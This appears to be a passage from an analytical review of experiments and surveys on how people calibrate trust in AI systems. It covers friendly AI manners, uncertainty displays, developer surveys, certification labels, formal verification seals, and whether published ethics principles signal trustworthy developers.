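Trust did differ between the accuracy groups on a questionnaire that participants filled in after every ten rounds (p = 0.013). But the groups also differed on its questions about familiarity with such systems (p = 0.0002) and general propensity to trust them (p = 0.03), and did not differ on its questions about how reliable the AI was. Half an hour with a scripted teammate shouldn't change a person's general propensity to trust machines much, so the groups may have differed from the start.

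In both games, the human teammate was right only 30% of the time, so the AI was the better guide in every group. Participants could choose well between the two without working out whether the AI was right 60% or 90% of the time. A stronger test would include a human teammate who was right 75% of the time, so that the better choice depended on which AI the participant had.

### Friendly machines

A human-like manner is an example of an irrelevant cue, but Schlicker and colleagues note that people often use it and that it can strongly raise perceived trustworthiness.

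In Bailey's first game, participants liked Pixie more than the plain AI, by about one standard deviation, but did not trust it significantly more (p = 0.078). The friendly manner seems to have weakened their response to accuracy. The more accurate version had 15 points more influence among people with the plain AI, but under 4 points more among people with Pixie. The difference between these two effects was only just significant (p = 0.042).

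Bailey concludes that people trusted the human-like AI more when it was unreliable. Its influence and final trust were both higher in that case, but neither difference was significant (4 points, p = 0.73, for influence and 1 point, p = 0.065, for trust). Bailey also reports that reliability had no main effect on influence, but the coefficient used for that claim compares only the two Pixie groups. Averaged over both manners, the accurate AI had about 9 points more influence.

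Pixie's warmth may be only part of the explanation. Bailey modelled Pixie's messages on how people work out a location from clues such as architecture and road signs, while the plain AI gave only its answer. Participants with Pixie therefore had more to read in their 90 seconds, and may have judged its arguments as well as its track record.

In the second game, every participant played one block of rounds in which the AI's messages contained face emojis, one with icon emojis such as flags, and one with no emojis. Emojis had no significant effect on trust, whether participants rated it each round or in the questionnaire. Bailey reports that emojis slightly raised ratings of the accurate AI's performance, by 3.5 points out of 100 for faces and 4.4 for icons. But the thesis's table of averages shows rises of about that size in ratings of the human teammate and almost no rise for the AI, so the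 labels may be swapped.

These results suggest that a friendly manner makes an AI more likeable and may distract people from its record, but they are too weak to show that friendliness reliably raises trust. Participants also saw thirty rounds of marked answers, which gave them an unusually good way to judge the AI without relying on its manner.

### Telling people about the limits

People may judge a system better if they are told in advance where it fails. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), using an AI that assesses photographs of moles for signs of melanoma. They recruited 418 people in Britain, most with no special knowledge of the subject. Each person judged 15 of the AI's predictions using three cues: a melanoma score, a reliability score based on how familiar the image was to the model, and a map of the areas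 that most influenced the prediction.

Participants received one of five introductions before they started. The most basic had no examples. Three others showed confident predictions, unconfident predictions, or one of each. The most detailed also demonstrated that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a mole could greatly change the prediction.

Compared with the most minimal introduction, the demonstration had some effect on ratings of individual predictions and on how well calibrated those ratings were, though the effect varied by measure. It did not affect scores on a 30-item questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole, after Ventura and colleagues controlled for individual differences such as propensity to trust. Whether the examples showed the AI at its most or least confident also made no difference.

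Participants saw different sets of 15 cases, and the AI did better in some sets than in others. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases mattered far more for calibration than the introduction did. They measured calibration as the distance between a person's ratings and the AI's actual performance. For trust ratings, the set of cases explained on average about 31% of the variation in this distance, and the introduction explained about 3%.

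That comparison makes the cases look more influential than they were. The distance between trust and performance depends partly on how well the AI did on each set of cases, so it will vary from set to set even if people ignore what they see. If everyone rated their trust at 70 out of 100, people whose AI was right 70% of the time would look perfectly calibrated, and people whose AI was right 90% of the time would be 20 points off. The trust ratings themselves don't have this problem. The cases and the introduction explained similar shares of the variation in those ratings, 6.4% and 5.4%.

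Earlier research does support the idea that people judge a system by what they see it do. In several experiments from around 2020, which Schlicker and colleagues summarise, lay people gave more weight to a few of their own experiences than to figures from large-scale tests. This can easily mislead them, because an AI that is right 80% of the time will typically score about ten percentage points above or below 80% in a run of 15 cases. However, a user's own cases may be more relevant than tests the developer ran in other conditions.

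Ventura and colleagues also expected calibration to improve over the 15 cases, but found no evidence that it did. This is not surprising, because participants never learned which moles were cancerous, which would have been the best cue. They had only a short lesson in spotting melanoma and the AI's own scores. By contrast, participants in Bailey's games could check the AI's answer after every round. Many users of real systems are in a situation closer to that of Ventura's participants.

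For each prediction, participants used separate sliders to rate their trust in it, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy. The three ratings were strongly correlated: 0.93 between trust and trustworthiness, 0.87 between trust and estimated accuracy, and 0.91 between trustworthiness and estimated accuracy. This may mean that a lay user's trust in a prediction is little more than an estimate of whether it is right, in which case misplaced trust would come from a wrong estimate. But people who see three similar sliders fifteen times may also set them all to the same position. And a single prediction about a mole gives people little reason to think about the developer's integrity, so these correlations don't show that integrity is irrelevant to trust.

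### Showing how sure the AI is

An AI can also display its uncertainty about each answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested three ways of doing this with 192 people in the United States. Participants answered eight hard medical questions using replies from GPT-4o mini, a small language model from 2024. The researchers chose four correct replies and four wrong ones. Participants could also click links or search the web before they answered.

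A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one score for the whole reply, a score for each step of the argument, or shading on individual words, which was darker where the model's uncertainty was higher.

Even without a display, people trusted the AI's correct replies more than its wrong ones. They agreed with about 83% of the correct replies and 52% of the wrong ones. Their confidence in the AI was 4.2 on a five-point scale when it was right and 2.8 when it was wrong. About 66% of their own answers were correct, compared with 50% of the AI's, so their checking helped.

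None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 65% with them. Shading the words raised overall agreement with the AI's replies from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose for both correct replies (to 89%) and wrong ones (to 57%), so people were no better at telling them apart. People who saw scores for each step clicked on links for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. One of them explained that the AI had already summarised all the key information.

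The model generated the uncertainty scores, and such scores are often too confident even when the answer is wrong. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left them unadjusted to reflect what current methods produce. So people who stopped searching the web and relied on the scores replaced a fairly relevant cue with a less relevant one. Better scores might well have helped, but the most detailed displays gave people more information about the AI's confidence without making them better at catching its mistakes.

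### Developers and their coding tools

None of the participants in these experiments worked with their AI for long, but software developers have used AI tools at work for years. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveys tens of thousands of developers annually. According to its *A look back before we look forward* (2026), 44% of developers used AI tools in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025.

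The share of developers who trusted the accuracy of AI tools fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025 (Rowe, *Survey*, 2025), and active distrust rose from 31% to 46% (Shein, *Stack Overflow*, 2025). ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) also gives the share of developers who view AI tools favourably, allowing a comparison across three years.

| Share of developers who... | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
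| View AI tools favourably | 72% | 60% | 62% |
| Trust the accuracy of AI tools | 43% | 33% | different question |
| Distrust the accuracy of AI tools | 31% | 46% | different question |

Trust in AI coding tools fell between 2024 and 2025, even though the tools improved a lot. Developers who took up AI late may have been more sceptical than those who started early. People may also have handed over harder tasks, or raised their standards as the tools got better. Many developers also complained about "almost right" code, which ADTmag describes as code that looks plausible and compiles but still wastes their time. An obvious error is a useful sign that the code needs checking. If better tools make fewer obvious errors, a larger share of the remaining ones will be hard to spot, and developers may reasonably become more wary.

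It is also possible that trust was too high in 2024 and that the fall brought it closer to the level the tools' performance justified. The survey can't confirm or rule this out because it doesn't record how well the tools worked for each respondent.

In 2026 trust seemed to recover spectacularly. Stack Overflow (2026) reported that 87% of respondents had some level of trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. But the answer options had changed. Instead of rating their trust in the tools' accuracy, 14,304 respondents said under what conditions they trusted the output:

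- 48% trusted it when they could easily verify it.
- 16% trusted it for many tasks, but not for important work decisions.
- 16% trusted it for low-risk tasks only.
- 12% did not trust it for most tasks.
- 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions.

The 87% excludes only those who did not trust AI for most tasks and the few who were unsure or did not use it. A developer who distrusted the tools' accuracy in 2025 could truthfully pick the first answer in 2026 without having changed their mind. By Mayer and colleagues' definition, someone who trusts an AI only when they can check its work barely trusts it.

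Developers appear to rely on AI most where they can easily catch its mistakes. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that among those who develop with AI, 67% use it to write code in areas they know well and 61% for debugging, but only 20% to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. *Developers trust AI agents yet still verify code manually* (Daws, 2026) reports that AI agents are among developers' top tools for writing and testing code, but that manual checks still determine what reaches production. Company rules may explain some of this pattern, and many developers never run live systems.

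Among daily users, 71% viewed AI favourably, compared with 62% of all respondents. Using AI may lead people to view it more favourably, or people who already like it may use it more. Overall, use grew as AI became more capable, but trust did not grow between 2024 and 2025. Because the survey question changed, it is unknown how trust changed in 2026.

### When there is no right answer

Every experiment above used questions with known correct answers, such as which city a photograph came from or whether a mole was a melanoma. Benk and Sokol (2026) argue in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* that researchers have extended the idea of calibrated trust far beyond problems like these.

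They imagine a hiker at a fork in a foggy trail, with a storm coming. An AI correctly advises that the left path is shorter. The hiker takes it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The hiker's trust in the AI matched its accuracy, but we can infer very little from that about whether taking the left path was a good decision. Perhaps the hiker should have turned back, waited for the fog to clear or called someone with more experience.

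Decision theorists call a problem a "small world" if the possible states and consequences are known, even if some of the probabilities are not. In a "large world", people don't know all the possibilities and often can't find them out. Benk and Sokol say that calibration makes sense only in small worlds, because it assumes three things. Somebody must know which outputs are correct. The standard for judging them must stay the same, although an AI may change what its user wants. And the goals and options must be fixed in advance, so that the user only has to decide whether to accept the AI's advice.

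One reply is that calibration just needs more rigorous mathematics. Benk and Sokol discuss a 2024 framework by Guo and colleagues that builds on statistical decision theory. Researchers assign a value to every outcome, calculate how well a perfectly rational person would do with the same information, and compare real people with that benchmark. In related work, Hullman and colleagues (2025) found that studies of AI-assisted decisions often don't fully specify the decision problem. They suggest that without such a framework, researchers can describe what people do but can't rigorously determine what those people should have done.

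Benk and Sokol answer that this framework works only when somebody has already defined the decision problem. They agree that many studies are underspecified, but think that requiring every study to specify its values and options would exclude the decisions that matter most.

The reply is right about the experiments above. Bailey could have made the case for undertrust clearer by saying what a correct answer was worth and what a rational player would have scored. But Benk and Sokol are right that no such calculation would have helped the hiker, who was asking the wrong question.

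Their objection limits how far anyone can generalise from the experimental results. It doesn't overturn those results, and they don't claim that it does. They accept that calibration is useful for well-defined problems, and identifying a city or a melanoma is a very well-defined problem. But even if people's trust follows an AI's accuracy at geography, it might not follow the quality of the AI's advice on how to run a rescue.

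The limit is also less severe because large decisions usually contain small ones that can be checked. People can find out by evening whether anyone was in a house, even if nobody can ever say for certain whether the crew should have started on the north bank. Jacovi and colleagues' idea of a contract also helps. The hiker's AI was trustworthy for finding the shorter path but not for getting anyone home safely, and a hiker who kept those two contracts separate would have known to ask about shelter.

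The hardest case for calibrating trust is an AI that changes its user's goals. A coding agent might propose a design that the developer had not considered but comes to prefer. There is then no fixed standard for judging whether the developer trusted the agent too much. This may be one reason so few developers trust AI with important decisions, since they can't test whether they are building the right thing the way they can test whether the code works.

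## Do stated principles and certification labels raise trust?

The medic may have to depend on the search agent before she has seen how well it works at night. But she may have read that its developer is committed to safety and privacy, or noticed a certification label on the controller. Reading these things might change how much she trusts the agent, even though it doesn't change how many people the agent finds.

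Writers on AI ethics have mostly assumed that ethics principles raise trust. Duenser and Douglas searched a collection of papers on responsible AI for the word "trust" and kept the 172 that discussed it in some detail. They sorted these papers by the Australian government's eight AI ethics principles. Transparency and explainability came up in 108 papers, accountability in 23, reliability and safety in 23, privacy in 21, fairness in 20 and contestability in 8. Many papers assumed that explaining a system would "build trust". Where there was evidence, it was mixed. Explanations sometimes made people more willing to trust an AI, but transparency sometimes made them less willing.

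These counts show what researchers chose to write about, which may have little to do with what users care about. The papers also came from a project on how to design responsible AI, so the review could easily have missed psychological experiments on trust.

### How a declaration could raise trust

Duenser and Douglas suggest that principles could raise trust by signalling shared values or sound procedures, or by letting trust in a developer carry over to its AI. Shared values only help if the principle concerns something the user cares about. A promise to delete all footage of people's homes after each rescue may raise the medic's trust in the search agent if she cares about privacy, but it won't do much if she only cares about finding survivors.

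Procedures inspire trust only if both the medic and the developer see the rules as legitimate. Rules can also reduce trust, because the medic may think less of a developer that seems to behave well only because it has to.

Trust transfer requires no understanding of AI, so nearly everybody can do it. People might transfer trust to an AI from its developer, an organization that certified it, or the online shop that sells it. Distrust can transfer in the same way.

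Transparency is a special case because, as Reinhardt has argued, being able to see how a system works makes it less risky to use and so reduces the need for trust. An explanation does this less, because the user still has to trust the developer to have explained the system accurately.

### Adding a label to a familiar system

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) combined interviews with 12 lay people and a survey of 302 people in Switzerland, whose ages and genders matched the census. The study used the Digital Trust Label, an existing label from the Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation. To award it, auditors check a company's digital service against 35 criteria covering security, data protection, reliability and "fair user interaction", which includes treating all users equally, and a committee of auditing experts double-checks the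 result. The label lasts three years, with two audits in that time.

In the survey, each person picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music preferences, route planning or price comparison). They rated their trust in each system and their willingness to use it from 0 to 100. After reading about the label and answering questions about it, they rated both systems again, this time assuming that each had received the label.

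| Average rating, 0–100 | Without label | With label | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 | 6.6 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 | 8.4 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 | 4.6 |

All four rises were statistically significant. Scharowski and colleagues conclude that the label had a larger effect when the stakes were high. That seems right for willingness to use, but doubtful for trust, because initial trust ratings varied more for the high-stakes systems. Measured in standard deviations of those initial ratings, trust rose by 0.30 for high stakes and 0.27 for low. People still trusted a labelled high-stakes system less (58) than an unlabelled low-stakes one (67).

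When asked directly, 81% of respondents said they would rather use an AI with a label than one without, and 71% said a label would make them more likely to accept an AI's decision. More respondents wanted a label in their high-stakes scenario (63%) than in their low-stakes one (22%).

The survey's main weakness is that it had no control group that rated the systems twice without hearing about a label in between. Before the second rating, respondents had rated the importance of the label's criteria and said whether a label would make them more accepting. They could easily guess what the researchers were interested in, and those who had just said a label would help had a reason to raise their ratings. Some of the nine points may come from this. The foundation that created the label also contributed 2,500 Swiss francs towards the survey sample, although the researchers designed and analysed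 the study independently.

### What the interviews added

In interviews lasting 60 to 90 minutes, most of the concerns people raised were about how companies store data, who else can see it, and whether someone could steal it. The label addressed these concerns well, and interviewees liked the idea that experts had checked something they couldn't check themselves.

But the label didn't show interviewees how often an AI was right. One wanted a criterion to show that a system had been correct 99% of the time rather than 80%. Some feared that a label without such figures could produce "blind trust". The label does have reliability criteria, but the example Scharowski and colleagues give is about keeping the service running, not accuracy. Yet the label raised survey respondents' trust in systems that diagnose illnesses and screen job applicants. A respondent who trusted a diagnosis more because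 the company encrypts its data was using a poor cue to its accuracy.

The interviewers also compared the label's definitions with what people had expected the words to mean. The definition of security matched the expectations of 11 of the 12 interviewees, compared with 9 for data protection, 8 for reliability and only 2 for fair user interaction. Survey respondents rated the importance of fair user interaction at 81 out of 100, but the survey could not have revealed this mismatch. If its respondents resembled the interviewees, most of them were rating something that the auditors don't check.

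Some interviewees were unimpressed. One described the four criteria as "Beautiful words, but all blah blah blah". Another pointed to organic food, which has about twenty competing labels that shoppers can hardly tell apart. Several wanted to know who had created the label and who awards it, and thought auditors should have no financial ties to the companies they assess.

When a system lacks such a label, people also cannot tell whether it failed the audit or its developer never applied. Scharowski and colleagues therefore think certification labels are better at signalling trustworthiness than untrustworthiness.

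### Labels that list principles

de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, avoided the problem of asking everyone twice by showing the label to some people and not to others. In their first experiment, 128 people imagined applying for a job at a company that used an AI called MyJob to decide who got an interview. On seven-point scales, those who saw a certification label gave MyJob about 0.95 points more cognitive trust and 0.84 points more affective trust. They were also more willing to use it, by 1.1 points.

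The second experiment, with 232 people, comes closest to testing stated principles. One group saw no label, one saw the plain label, and one saw a version that also listed the seven requirements for trustworthy AI from the European Commission's expert group, such as transparency and accountability. The plain label raised cognitive trust by 2.06 points and affective trust by 1.53, while the version with the list raised them by 2.63 and 1.97. Listing the principles added about half a point to each.

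It is hard to know why. People may have read the principles and liked them, or a label with more writing on it may just have looked more thorough. A label with seven irrelevant items would have helped separate these explanations. de Almeida and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check how participants understood the labels, and the Swiss interviews suggest that people can find a principle impressive while misunderstanding what it covers.

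The size of the effect is also uncertain. The plain label raised cognitive trust more than twice as much in the second experiment as in the first, although the scenario was the same. Both experiments used convenience samples of mostly young people, recruited through social media and direct messages, which may explain the difference.

The third experiment was much better in this respect. It had 846 participants, recruited to match the British population by age, gender and ethnicity. Each person rated two fictional systems, either MyJob and a university admissions system or two that recommended music and television series. For one group, the first system in each pair had the label with the principles and the second had none. The other group saw no labels.

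| Average rating, 1–7 | Group that saw a label | Group that saw no labels |
|---|---|---|
| First system: cognitive trust | 5.06 (labelled) | 4.27 |
| First system: affective trust | 4.69 (labelled) | 3.75 |
| Second system: cognitive trust | 3.92 (unlabelled) | 4.21 |
| Second system: affective trust | 3.53 (unlabelled) | 3.66 |

The label raised both cognitive and affective trust, by about the same amount whether the stakes were high or low. This agrees with the Swiss results after accounting for the spread of the ratings. Affective trust rose at least as much as cognitive trust here, although de Almeida and colleagues conclude that labels work mainly through cognitive trust. Their affective scale includes the statement "MyJob cares about my well-being", so a certificate seems to make people more willing to believe that recruitment software cares about them.

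People who could compare the unlabelled system with a labelled one also gave the unlabelled system about 0.3 points less cognitive trust and were less willing to use it. The difference in affective trust was not significant. If this happens in real markets, a good product whose maker can't afford an audit could lose trust because a competitor has a certificate.

Two features of the design make these results harder to interpret. Everyone read that some AI systems have certificates, and each unlabelled system came with a sentence saying it had not received one. People might well trust a product less when told this than when nobody mentions certificates, so the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of a label. The researchers also randomised which system came first. By their description, about half of the people in the label group rated the unlabelled system before they saw the labelled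 one, so the label could not have lowered their trust. de Almeida and colleagues found no sign that the order mattered, which is odd if seeing a label first causes the drop. But the drop was small, and their test may have been too weak to detect a difference.

### Red, yellow and green

A graded label can show that a product did badly, which a certificate cannot. In *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, Pfeuffer (2026) tested a traffic-light label on 100 people in Germany and Austria. They saw sixteen invented smart fridges and voice assistants with invented brands. Some products had a red, yellow or green label for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness, and some had none. Pfeuffer explained that the grade combined the European Commission's seven criteria, but not how they were combined.

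Trust, acceptance, intention to use, and the extra amount people would pay all rose with the grade. The statistical evidence was very strong, but this is unsurprising because the products differed in little except a coloured light.

Pfeuffer had assigned the grades at random to products that didn't exist, so people followed grades that had no connection to any system's trustworthiness. Users would follow accurate grades too, which helps them if whoever awards the grades does it well. Wrong grades will lead users to trust systems too much or too little.

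Unlabelled products received about the same ratings as those with a yellow light. Pfeuffer calls this a bias and argues for compulsory labels. Assuming that an unknown product is middling is sensible if most AI products are middling. But it would be a mistake where labels are voluntary, because companies that expect a red light won't apply for a label, so unlabelled products will tend to be worse than average.

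The grades had a stronger effect on people who rated their own AI literacy highly. They trusted green products more than other participants did and red products less. People with high general trust in AI showed the same pattern.

Pfeuffer also asked people to rate the brands at the end. The label made no difference to these ratings, and the data were about 25 times more likely if the label had no effect than if it had one. So trust in a product didn't transfer to its maker. But each brand appeared only once, next to one product, so participants may not have remembered which logo went with which colour. The experiment also doesn't show whether trust in a familiar maker transfers to a new product, which is the direction that matters for ethics principles.

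### Certificates and proofs that made little difference

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024), a preregistered online study, found that seals on AI systems generally did not affect people's trust, though trust did rise among people who trusted the institution that had issued the seal. Trust transfer would predict this, since a seal can only transfer trust that people already have in its issuer. But people who trust certifiers may differ from others in many other ways, and researchers can't easily rule out those differences by assigning trust in an institution at random.

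Wischnewski and colleagues also included seals for formal verification. They found that people understood these seals least, but wanted this kind of check most. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a certain property. Unlike testing, which can only cover a limited number of cases, a proof can cover every possible input. For example, it could guarantee that an AI financial adviser will never recommend a high-risk portfolio to a risk-averse client.

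Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for roboadvisors*, tested whether a mathematical proof that an AI financial adviser works correctly would raise trust. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an online bank's adviser invest as much of it as they liked. A quarter of them had an AI adviser called FinBot and no information about quality checks. Others had a FinBot certified by TÜV, a German agency well known for inspecting cars, or a FinBot that had been mathematically proved to work correctly. The rest had a certified human adviser called Holger Müller.

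| Adviser | Average trust, 1–5 | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no information on checks | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| AI, certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| AI, mathematically proved | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |
| Human, certified | 3.27 | €59,696 | €62,500 |

Neither the certificate nor the proof significantly affected trust in the AI or how much money people gave it. But people with the FinBot that came with the proof felt they had a clearer idea of how it worked than people who knew of no checks (3.30 versus 2.95 out of 5).

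Tausch and colleagues point to the higher median investment in the proved adviser and suggest that seals might influence behaviour unconsciously. The difference is weak evidence for this because it wasn't significant (p = 0.42 on a test suited to such uneven data). People tended to choose round numbers, so a few of them moving from €50,000 to €80,000 could shift the median a lot.

Afterwards, the researchers told half of the participants that their adviser had gained 10% a year for five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. An investment of €50,000 would have grown to about €80,500 in the first case and shrunk to about €42,900 in the second. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss, which is a very large difference, and people rated the successful adviser as more dependable (4.9 against 3.4 out of 7).

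Tausch and colleagues find this worrying, because participants had read that the market was partly responsible for the result. A single run of returns is weak evidence of an adviser's quality, while a proof is conclusive about the property it covers. That is a fair criticism, but the participants had a point too. For someone who mainly wants a profit, returns are noisy but relevant evidence, whereas a proof that FinBot respects its clients' preferences doesn't show that it will make them money.

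### Why the results differ

Some experiments found a clear effect of labels on trust and others found none.

| Experiment | What people compared, or what differed between groups | Effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Scharowski and colleagues, 302 people | The same system before and after it received a label | Rise of 7 to 9 points out of 100 |
| de Almeida and colleagues, third experiment, 846 people | A certified system or one described as uncertified | 0.8 to 0.9 points higher on a seven-point scale |
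| Pfeuffer, 100 people | Similar products with different grades or no label | Rose with the grade |
| Tausch and colleagues, 520 people | A certified adviser or one with no information about checks | No significant effect |

The proposed "trust tipping point" doesn't explain very well why one AI label raised trust and the other didn't. Tausch and colleagues cite research on website seals by Adam and colleagues (2020), who suggested that a seal raises trust only in websites that people don't already trust much. In de Almeida and colleagues' third experiment, cognitive trust in the uncertified system was about 54% of the way up the scale. In Tausch and colleagues' experiment, trust in the adviser without checks was also about 54% of the way up. The scales used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the starting points look too similar to account for the different results. The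 Swiss label also raised trust in low-stakes systems that people already trusted fairly well.

A shortage of participants doesn't explain the difference either. The FinBot results make it unlikely that the certificate raised trust by more than about an eighth of a standard deviation, while the label in the British experiment raised cognitive trust by about two thirds of a standard deviation.

The wording probably explains more. People who saw the label on MyJob read that a panel of experts had verified that MyJob met criteria for trustworthy AI. People with the certified FinBot read that it met standards and followed appropriate processes, but also that this "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". People with the proved FinBot were warned that the proof did not guarantee appropriate processes. Few labels on real products include such frank disclaimers.

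If the warnings explain the difference, labels may raise trust partly because people read too much into them. Tausch and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Houston and Taylor in which consumers took a seal for online shops as a sign of good products, although the seal covered business and security practices. An honest description of what an auditor checked might raise trust less than a vague one but leave it better calibrated. Showing people the same label with and without the warning would test this.

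The amount of other information may also matter. People knew almost nothing about MyJob beyond what it did and its label. FinBot's clients had been through a simulated interview and seen a proposed portfolio, so the certificate was a smaller part of what they knew. Contrast could also matter, because Pfeuffer's participants saw products with and without labels, as shoppers do. The medic, however, has been assigned one search agent and has no agent with a different label to compare it with.

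People in these experiments also never used the systems. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the consulting company OwnYourAI, describes an online experiment in which 644 people used an AI to identify bacterial infestations. Before they started, participants trusted a certified system more than an uncertified one (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant with it. Afterwards, the certificate no longer had a direct effect on trust, and the system's reliability mattered most. When a system performed badly, people were more disappointed if it was certified, and this disappointment lowered their trust.

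The company sells advice on AI governance, and its summary gives few details of the method, so the figures deserve some caution. But the pattern agrees with the FinBot experiment, in which results affected trust more than certificates did. It also fits Mayer and colleagues' expectation that integrity matters most at the start of a relationship. The effect on calibration was partly good, since OwnYourAI reports that people with an unreliable system followed its correct advice more often when it was certified.

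### The developer's own word

A certification label indicates that somebody has checked a system, while published ethics principles usually come from the developer alone. None of the experiments above tested how people respond to a developer's ethics principles without a label, so their results may not apply to principles alone.

There are good reasons to expect stated principles to raise trust less than certification labels do. Tausch and colleagues draw on signalling theory, which describes how a better-informed party can reveal its qualities to a less-informed one, and they mention the idea that people favour signals that are reliable and costly. An audit takes time and money, and a company can fail it. A careless developer can post a page of principles on a website as easily as a careful one. If users can't tell which developers mean what they post, they may reasonably ignore all such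 statements.

"Ethics-washing" is when a company publishes principles to look responsible without changing what it does. The Swiss respondents seem to have been wary of companies judging themselves. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award a label, 49% answered the government, 37% a non-governmental organization, and only 5% a company. Interviewees also stressed that a label would be "empty promises" unless companies kept to its criteria.

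An official mark doesn't end such suspicions. Scharowski and colleagues give the example of the CE mark, which some manufacturers put on products that don't meet European standards. This led to extra quality labels, which added to consumers' confusion.

Professionals may be more open to self-certification than lay people are. In interviews reported in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), practitioners' trust in an AI label depended most on its usability and the credibility of the authority behind it, but they were divided over whether developers should certify themselves or a third party should do it. Some may favor self-certification because they can check a developer's claims better than lay people can, or because they expect to pay for third-party audits.

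Two results come fairly close to testing whether a company's unsupported word raises trust. Pfeuffer showed participants some products with an advertising line, such as "Listens. Thinks things through." These lines had no effect on trust, even when the product had no label. In the FinBot experiment, the text introducing the proved adviser named no outside body that had checked the proof, so participants had little more than the bank's word for it. Their trust didn't rise.

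Neither a voice assistant's slogan nor a mathematical proof is a proper substitute for an ethics pledge. The slogan makes no commitment about how the company will behave, and the proof is much harder for most people to understand than a promise to protect their data. A direct test would give three groups the same AI. The first would get no further information, the second would get the developer's own principles, and the third would get the same principles with confirmation from an independent auditor. To study ethics-washing, researchers could have a fourth group read the principles and then learn that the developer had changed nothing after publishing them. If that group trusted the AI less than the first group did, publishing empty principles would be worse for a developer than publishing none.

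### Which principles people value

Respondents in the Swiss survey rated the importance of security at 88 out of 100 on average, data protection at 85, fair user interaction at 81 and reliability at 77. The differences are modest because people who rate each criterion separately can call all of them important without having to choose between them. Asking them to choose, for example between a more accurate agent and one that keeps less footage, would reveal more about their priorities.

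Reliability ranked last in the survey, but this doesn't show that people value privacy above performance. The label's reliability criteria had little to do with accuracy, which interviewees complained was missing. The ranking therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with the evidence that people respond strongly to investment results.

People's priorities also depend on their position. Duenser and Douglas point out that a doctor may consider a diagnostic AI trustworthy while the patient does not. The doctor can choose whether to follow its advice and may care most about how often it is right. The patient has to depend on the doctor, the AI and the company that supplied it, and might care more about being able to challenge a decision. In a rescue, the medic wants an agent that finds people, while the people in the houses may also want to know what happens to the footage.

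Duenser and Douglas note that culture can also affect people's willingness to trust an AI. The evidence on labels comes largely from Switzerland, Germany, Austria and Britain, and much of it uses criteria written for the European Commission, so generalising to other parts of the world would be risky. TÜV is well known in Germany but would mean little to many people elsewhere. Nearly half of the Swiss respondents wanted the government to award labels, but people who distrust their government would probably prefer someone else.

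People may also ask for checks that don't change their trust. Participants in Wischnewski and colleagues' study wanted verification more than any other check, but those in Tausch and colleagues' study trusted a verified adviser no more than one without any checks.

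## Do AI systems behave as their developers' principles say?

Certification labels sometimes raise people's trust, and published ethics principles may too. Whether principles should raise the medic's trust in the search agent depends on how often untrustworthy developers publish them and whether the systems behave as the principles say.

### What a declaration is worth as evidence

To illustrate the value of a signal like this with invented figures, suppose that half of all developers are trustworthy, and that 90% of the trustworthy ones and 80% of the others publish principles. Out of 100 developers, 45 trustworthy ones and 40 others will have published. If the medic learns that her developer is among these 85, her confidence that it is trustworthy should rise from 50% to 45/85, or about 53%.

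Suppose that 60% of trustworthy developers and 10% of the others would pass an outside audit. Then 30 of the 50 trustworthy developers and 5 of the 50 others pass, so a pass should raise her belief to 30/35, or about 86%.

| What the medic learns (invented figures) | Share of trustworthy developers | Share of other developers | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| It published principles | 90% | 80% | 53% |
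| It published none | 10% | 20% | 33% |
| It passed an outside audit | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| It failed an outside audit | 40% | 90% | 31% |

Passing the audit is much better evidence of trustworthiness than publishing principles. Fewer trustworthy developers pass the audit than publish principles, but passing is six times as common among them as among other developers, while publishing principles is only slightly more common. With these figures, the medic would learn more from finding that her developer had published no principles than from finding that it had.

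### Why principles may not change conduct

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, gave reasons to think that real declarations of ethical principles are weak signals of how developers will act. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published such principles for AI. Mittelstadt argued that signing up to a code without clear, enforceable obligations "costs developers nothing" and can immediately improve their reputation.

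Many of these initiatives had settled on principles much like those of medical ethics. But Mittelstadt argued that principles work in medicine because of conditions that AI development lacks. Doctors share the aim of promoting patients' health and have a duty to put patients' interests first, whereas AI companies' main duty is to their shareholders. Medicine also has a long history of professional norms, which doctors revised after abuses such as the Tuskegee syphilis study. Ethics committees and professional boards turn broad principles into rules for particular cases. Doctors who break the rules can lose their licence to practise, while most software engineers don't need a licence.

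Without all this, each developer has to decide what a word like "fairness" requires, and may choose the cheapest interpretation. Mittelstadt also cites a meta-analysis of research on professional conduct, which found that codes had no discernible effect on unethical behaviour unless organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

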